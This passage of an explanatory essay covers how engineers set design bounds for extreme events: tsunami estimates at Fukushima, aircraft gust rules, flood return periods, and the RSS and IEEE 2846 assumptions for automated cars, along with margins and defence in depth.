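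Hindsight affects the cases that do get investigated. Once a wave has come over the wall, the estimate that predicted it looks decisive, and those that predicted smaller waves look careless. INPO (2012), the US nuclear operators' safety institute, wrote that "on reflection" TEPCO and the wider industry had not been ready for such extreme conditions. If the whole industry was unprepared, TEPCO's lack of preparation is poor evidence that it reasoned worse than others. The higher tsunami estimates for its own site are better evidence, because TEPCO had them before the accident and could have taken interim precautions without knowing when a wave would come.

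The other cases can also be judged by the information people had at the time. Aquila's crew had noted the wind, and the tailwind was on the display at Warsaw. The Iberian blackout is harder to judge because a rapid overvoltage collapse was new to the European grid, although some of the weaknesses behind it were not. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) calls it the first of its kind. Power Magazine reports that the investigation panel found its root causes remarkably similar to those of a 2024 incident in southeastern Europe, and the panel's first step was to amend two recommendations from that earlier investigation.

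One of the panel's new recommendations is that grid operators routinely investigate any unexpected plant disconnection, even when the grid is operating normally. A plant that disconnects too early under those conditions does little harm, but investigating it can reveal a wrong setting before many plants face the same voltage rise at once.

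## Safety standards and records of extreme events

The limits of a 5.7-metre tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi and a 10-knot tailwind at Warsaw were set years before anything exceeded them. Many such limits come from standards and regulations. The people who write these know that natural events will sometimes exceed a limit, so they have to decide how rare that should be and what should happen when it does.

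### The event to design for

Nuclear engineers must design a plant to withstand a set of *design-basis events*, such as earthquakes, floods, tornadoes and fires, without endangering its staff or the public. After a design-basis earthquake, for example, the safety systems must still be able to shut the reactor down and keep it safe. Anything more severe is called "beyond design basis". Poor design or handling can also turn an event inside the design basis into one outside it, as happened at Three Mile Island in 1979.

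US regulators specify the gust that a large aircraft has to withstand in more detail. The current rule, eCFR's *§ 25.341 Gust and turbulence loads*, describes a gust that builds up smoothly to a peak and dies away again:

U = (U_ds/2) × (1 − cos(πs/H)), for s between 0 and 2H.

Here s is the distance the aircraft has flown into the gust, and H is the distance to the peak, both in feet. The peak speed is

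U_ds = U_ref × F_g × (H/350)^(1/6).

The factor F_g depends on the aircraft and rises to 1 at its maximum operating altitude. The reference speed U_ref falls in straight lines between three points:

| Altitude | Reference gust speed |
|---|---|
| Sea level | 56 ft/s (17.1 m/s) |
| 15,000 feet | 44 ft/s (13.4 m/s) |
| 60,000 feet | 20.86 ft/s (6.4 m/s) |

These are equivalent airspeeds, which express a gust's effect as if the air had sea-level density. In the thin air at 60,000 feet, the last gust actually moves at about 68 feet per second.

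Engineers must try enough values of H between 30 and 350 feet to find the worst gust for each part of the structure. The shortest gust is about a third weaker than the longest, but it may shake a particular part harder. The rule halves the reference gust at the aircraft's highest design speed, so an aircraft's protection in rough air depends partly on the decision of how fast to fly.

This is a bounded model. The same rule also requires a calculation with continuous random turbulence, which has no largest value, but the calculation converts the turbulence into a single load that the structure must bear. If an automatic system reduces the loads, engineers may include it in the analysis, but they have to account for its nonlinearities, such as a control surface reaching the end of its travel. The analysis therefore includes only the control authority that the system has.

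### Return periods

Engineers often choose a flood or an earthquake by its *return period*. A return period of T years means that the chance of an exceedance in any one year is 1/T, so the chance of a year without one is 1 − 1/T. If the years are independent, the chance of n such years in a row is (1 − 1/T)ⁿ. Therefore

P(at least one exceedance in n years) = 1 − (1 − 1/T)ⁿ.

A plant built for the 100-year flood has a 33 per cent chance of meeting a larger one in 40 years. If it is built for the 10,000-year flood, the chance falls to 0.4 per cent. But 100 such plants at independent sites accumulate 4,000 plant-years in the same period, and the chance that at least one of them meets a larger flood is again 33 per cent. A regulator responsible for all 100 should therefore expect to deal with such a flood eventually, even though the owner of any one plant can reasonably call it remote.

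These figures assume that T is right, but nobody has 10,000 years of measurements. A 100-year record has a 99 per cent chance of containing no 10,000-year flood. If a river has stayed below some level for a century, the return period for exceeding that level is, with 95 per cent confidence, at least about 34 years. Engineers have to estimate longer return periods by extrapolating from smaller floods, and errors in the assumed tail of the distribution matter most for these estimates. If the 10,000-year flood really comes once in 1,000 years, the chance that at least one of the 100 sites has an exceedance rises from 33 to 98 per cent.

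Dependence between sites also changes the figures. Suppose the 100 plants stand in ten groups of ten, and a flood that reaches one plant always reaches its whole group. The chance of any exceedance in 40 years falls to about 4 per cent, but each one affects ten plants at once. The average number of flooded plants stays the same, but emergency services that could help one plant may be unable to help ten.

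In a changing climate, we can no longer assume that the chance of an extreme event is the same every year. If the annual chance of exceeding today's 100-year flood rises steadily from 1 to 3 per cent over 40 years, the chance of at least one exceedance in that time is 55 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if the annual chance stays at 1 per cent.

Regulators sometimes revise bounds without having found stronger disturbances. The gust table in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) ended at 50,000 feet, with a value of 26 feet per second. An amendment published that December extended it to 60,000 feet. The new line still passes through 26 feet per second at 50,000 feet, so the reference gust below that altitude stayed the same, while aircraft that fly higher gained a bound. TEPCO's revision after 2002, by contrast, was a new estimate of the hazard.

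### Limits on other drivers

Much of the disturbance an automated car faces comes from other people. A pedestrian on the pavement could jump into the road at any moment, but a car that always allowed for this would hardly move. Under IEEE 2846, a standard for automated driving from the engineering association IEEE (2022), developers therefore assume limits on *reasonably foreseeable* behaviour, meaning behaviour that is "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

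The standard lists the quantities that need a limit in each of several common scenarios. When one car follows another, the list includes how hard the car ahead may brake. When a pedestrian crosses the road, it includes the person's speed, reaction time and how quickly they may turn. The standard gives these limits as symbols and leaves developers to find the numbers, which can vary widely. A literature review for the standard found pedestrian speeds ranging from an average of 1.5 metres per second on a crosswalk to a maximum of 12.4 for someone running across an intersection, which is about the top speed of a world-record sprinter.

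In 2022 the IEEE knew of only two numerical assumptions about braking in regulation. German rules let a developer assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 metres per second squared, and a United Nations rule for lane-keeping systems treats any need to brake at more than 5 metres per second squared as an emergency.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, turned limits of this kind into a theorem. They call their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. A car travelling at speed v behind another at speed w must keep a distance of at least

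d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B),

or zero if this is negative. Here ρ is the follower's response time, a the most it may accelerate during that time, b the least it will brake afterwards, and B the most the leader will brake. The first three terms add up to the follower's stopping distance, and the last is the leader's.

The proof works by induction over time. No collision can occur while the gap is safe. When the gap becomes too small, the follower responds within ρ seconds and then brakes at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the follower has stopped. The follower therefore never hits the leader from behind, provided the leader does not reverse or brake harder than B. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof of the rule in the theorem prover KeYmaera X.

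Suppose both cars travel at 25 metres per second (90 kilometres per hour), with ρ = 0.5 seconds and a = 2, b = 6 and B = 8 metres per second squared. The follower needs 12.5 + 0.25 + 56.3 = 69.1 metres to stop and the leader needs 39.1, so the required gap is 30 metres. The table shows what happens if the follower keeps this gap and the leader stops more abruptly than assumed.

| Leader's braking | Gap that would have been enough | Impact speed with a 30-metre gap |
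|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s², as assumed | 30 m | No impact |
| 10 m/s² | 38 m | 9.7 m/s (35 km/h) |
| Stops dead | 69 m | 21.7 m/s (78 km/h) |

The second row uses the German limit. The last row is an extreme version of an example in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019), where a boulder falls onto the road and the leader hits it. In both rows the follower responds exactly as the theorem requires. If its brakes can deliver 7 metres per second squared instead of the guaranteed 6, it just avoids the crash in the second row, because the extra braking, which the calculation left out, makes up for the exceedance. In the last row, even braking at 10 metres per second squared would not prevent the crash.

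Koopman and colleagues also found a case that the original formula misses. The formula compares where the two cars stop, but a follower with better brakes than the leader can hit the leader while both are still moving, even though the follower's calculated stopping point is further back. They added a term for this case. They also list ways the assumptions can fail for the follower, such as hot brakes, a cargo spill or ice under only one car.

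### Not to blame, but not safe

Although the follower in the example obeyed the rule and is not responsible for the crash under RSS, its passengers were still in a collision.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make this distinction. Their example is a car surrounded by others on a busy highway. It cannot prevent them from driving into it, and it could avoid such situations altogether only by "staying in the parking lot". They therefore aim for a car that never causes an accident and that allows for reasonable mistakes by others, following the duty of care in tort law. If B were infinite, every car would have to treat the one ahead as if it were standing still, which requires the 69-metre gap in the table. They argue that regulators should choose such values because a higher B makes driving safer but slows traffic. This is the same drawback of a wide bound, but here other road users share it.

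One RSS rule requires a car to avoid an accident whenever it can do so without causing another, even if the car would not be at fault. But injury counts include crashes that nobody in the automated car could have prevented, and the public may care more about those counts than about fault.

Blame can also shift within a single accident. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a pedestrian whom another vehicle hit and threw into the path of a robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but struck the pedestrian too. It then lost track of the person and pulled over, dragging the pedestrian underneath. Someone else's driving led to the robotaxi's collision with the pedestrian, although Koopman and Widen think a more defensive robotaxi might have avoided it. The robotaxi's own wrong decision caused the dragging.

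### Hazards without a fault

A car can cause harm even when every part works and every other driver drives properly. ISO 26262, the main standard on functional safety in cars, deals with malfunctions. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers *functional insufficiencies*, where the specification was incomplete or the technology was not good enough for the situation.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, explain how the standard connects such an insufficiency to harm. Suppose a car's object detector misses too many obstacles. Bad weather or a vehicle with an unusual shape acts as a *triggering condition*, and the detector overlooks a stopped vehicle. The car then fails to brake, which is hazardous because the stopped vehicle is in its path, and it crashes unless another person reacts in time. If the detector misses the vehicle in a single image, the car can still avoid harm by braking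 harder a moment later, but a long run of misses can make the crash unavoidable.

Under the standard, developers first specify the car and its operating conditions. They identify hazards, set criteria for acceptable risk, and look for insufficiencies and the conditions that trigger them. They then test the known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones. If the risk is too high, they change the design. They keep monitoring the car once it is on the road.

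Waymo's drive into the flood fits this scheme well, because the sensors and brakes worked but the software responded inadequately. A disturbance that overpowers the machine fits less well. Czarnecki and Kuwajima point out that road friction affects whether a lack of braking leads to harm but does not change a camera's image, so in their version of the scheme it cannot be a triggering condition. Developers can still treat ice as a reason to restrict where the car drives, but the standard concentrates on functions that depend on interpreting the surroundings, and a car may slide even when those functions work correctly.

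The second edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* entered the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026 and still defines its subject in terms of functional insufficiencies. Its scope includes remote assistance when that can lead to hazards, and the backlog of requests during San Francisco's power cut is a good reason to include it.

According to IEEE's *May 2026 Status Report* (2026), the association published IEEE 3321, a step-by-step guide to applying IEEE 2846, in April 2025, and an amendment with more scenarios and road users in May 2026. The guide includes ways to set values for the limits, which the original standard left open.

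### Leaving the assumed conditions

If a car cannot handle ice, its developers can exclude icy roads from its operational design domain. A pilot or driver kept older machines within such limits. Koopman and Widen argue that an autonomous vehicle has to do this itself. It should refuse to start a trip outside its domain, and it needs an acceptably safe response when a sudden change forces it out.

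A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe. In the University of York's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) ask developers to argue in the safety case that the system is sufficiently safe within its defined operating context, and separately that it remains so outside that context. Their examples include a car that meets a flash flood too sudden to anticipate or avoid, and a farm robot approved for rain but not for snow, working in heavy rain that turns to sleet.

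The system first has to detect that it has crossed the boundary. Sensors are noisy and slow, so Hawkins and colleagues recommend a margin. A drone that can fly in winds of up to 15 kilometres per hour, with gusts of up to 20, might use 12 as its working limit. If the wind fluctuates around that limit, it may be better to treat the drone as outside the boundary for some minimum time, so that it does not switch back and forth with every reading. Where no sensor measures the relevant quantity, developers may need a substitute, such as using the setting of a car's automatic wipers to estimate the intensity of rain.

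Developers must define a *minimum risk strategy* for when the system is outside its design bounds. A submersible that has sunk too deep can return to its bounds by rising, but a car has no way to stop rain that exceeds its bounds. Handing control to a person may take too long. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers needed about 35 seconds to steer steadily after taking over, and a car moving at 25 metres per second covers 875 metres in that time. Stopping can also cause harm. According to Koopman and Widen, San Francisco's fire department counted 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency work, and some robotaxis had immobilised themselves to avoid a crash. The incidents delayed and distracted crews, though nobody definitively showed that any incident injured a person.

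Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing the domain into many small ones, each with its own bounds. In their calculations, a car on ice behind a car on a good surface needs a gap of more than half a kilometre at 25 metres per second. With separate domains, cars don't have to keep that gap on a dry summer road, where no one would accept it. The RSS proof holds within each small domain, and the remaining uncertainty is whether the car has selected the right one. It can select a cautious one before it has seen any danger, for example when the temperature approaches freezing near a bridge or a ball rolls into the street. Better decisions reduce risk here by using information earlier, but they help much less when the road changes from dry to icy during an emergency stop.

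### Protection beyond the bound

Some disturbances exceed design bounds too quickly for any strategy to respond, so engineers add protection that works without anyone recognising the danger in time. The simplest kind is physical margin. US rules require an aircraft's structure to withstand 1.5 times the largest load expected in service. Suppose steady flight puts a load of 1 g on a wing and the design gust adds 1.5 g, for a total of 2.5 g. The wing must then survive 3.75 g, which leaves 2.75 g for the gust. If the extra load is proportional to the gust's speed, the wing can survive a gust 83 per cent faster than the design gust, whatever the autopilot does.

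A margin is especially valuable where a slightly larger event would have much worse consequences, which nuclear engineers call a *cliff-edge effect*. A wave just below the top of a sea wall does little damage, but one slightly higher may flood the generators. By contrast, under input-to-state safety, the harm grows only gradually with the disturbance. According to IAEA course material (2024), margins should be large enough to avoid cliff edges. For equipment that is the last barrier against a large or early release of radioactivity, the margins must also cover hazards more severe than those in the design basis.

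Designers of nuclear plants must also consider *design extension conditions*, which are accidents more severe than the design basis or with additional failures. The IAEA added these to its design requirements in 2012 and revised the requirements in 2016. According to the text reproduced by Tokai University (2024), a plant must be able to remove heat even in natural hazards more severe than those its design is based on. This requirement addresses the weakness that led to the meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi.

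Independent layers of protection, often called defence in depth, guard against the failure of any one measure. If two backup systems each fail once in 100 demands and their failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000. But if one demand in 200 involves a flood that disables both because they stand in the same basement, they fail together about 50 times as often. An extreme event can disable several layers at once, so separating them can improve safety more than adding another. The outermost layer is emergency response, such as evacuation and rescue, which can reduce the number of people hurt after the system has left its safe set.

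Much of the evidence that these measures work is indirect. The survival of Fukushima Daiichi's three neighbours is encouraging, but four plants are too few to separate the effect of good protection from luck, especially as the wave's height differed between them. A layer of protection may also be weaker in practice than on paper. For example, the US regulator allowed the Indian Point plant to use fire insulation that lasted 24 minutes on cables where its own rule required an hour.

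### From compliance to accident rates

The IEEE's 2022 overview presents IEEE 2846 as the only standard that provides a framework for acceptable risk, but the working group writes on its own page, IEEE's *WG*, that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the overall system in all scenarios and does not cover errors of perception and prediction. The working group's description is more accurate, because the standard lists assumptions and does not give an accident rate. Hawkins and colleagues likewise assume that someone has already defined "sufficiently safe".

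The working group that chooses these assumptions had eight voting members in May 2026, all of them companies, including Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Uber. Regulators sometimes attended as observers. Companies know the technology best, but they also gain from limits that let their cars drive less cautiously, which is a reason to want published data supporting those limits.

The data would have to show how often real behaviour exceeds the limits. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose a target of one death per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the rate they give for human drivers. If one in 100 cases of the vehicle in front braking harder than B kills someone, such braking must occur less than once in ten million hours to meet the target, even if the software makes no mistakes and nothing else causes a death. The phrase "credible or measurable rate of occurrence" is far too vague to determine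 whether such braking is that rare.

A car's sensors can measure how hard the vehicle ahead brakes, so fleet operators could count how often that braking exceeds the design bound, including the many times it causes no damage. Thirty million representative hours without such an event would support, with 95 per cent confidence, the claim that these events are no more frequent than the required rate allows. Demonstrating the target from deaths alone would take three billion hours without a death.
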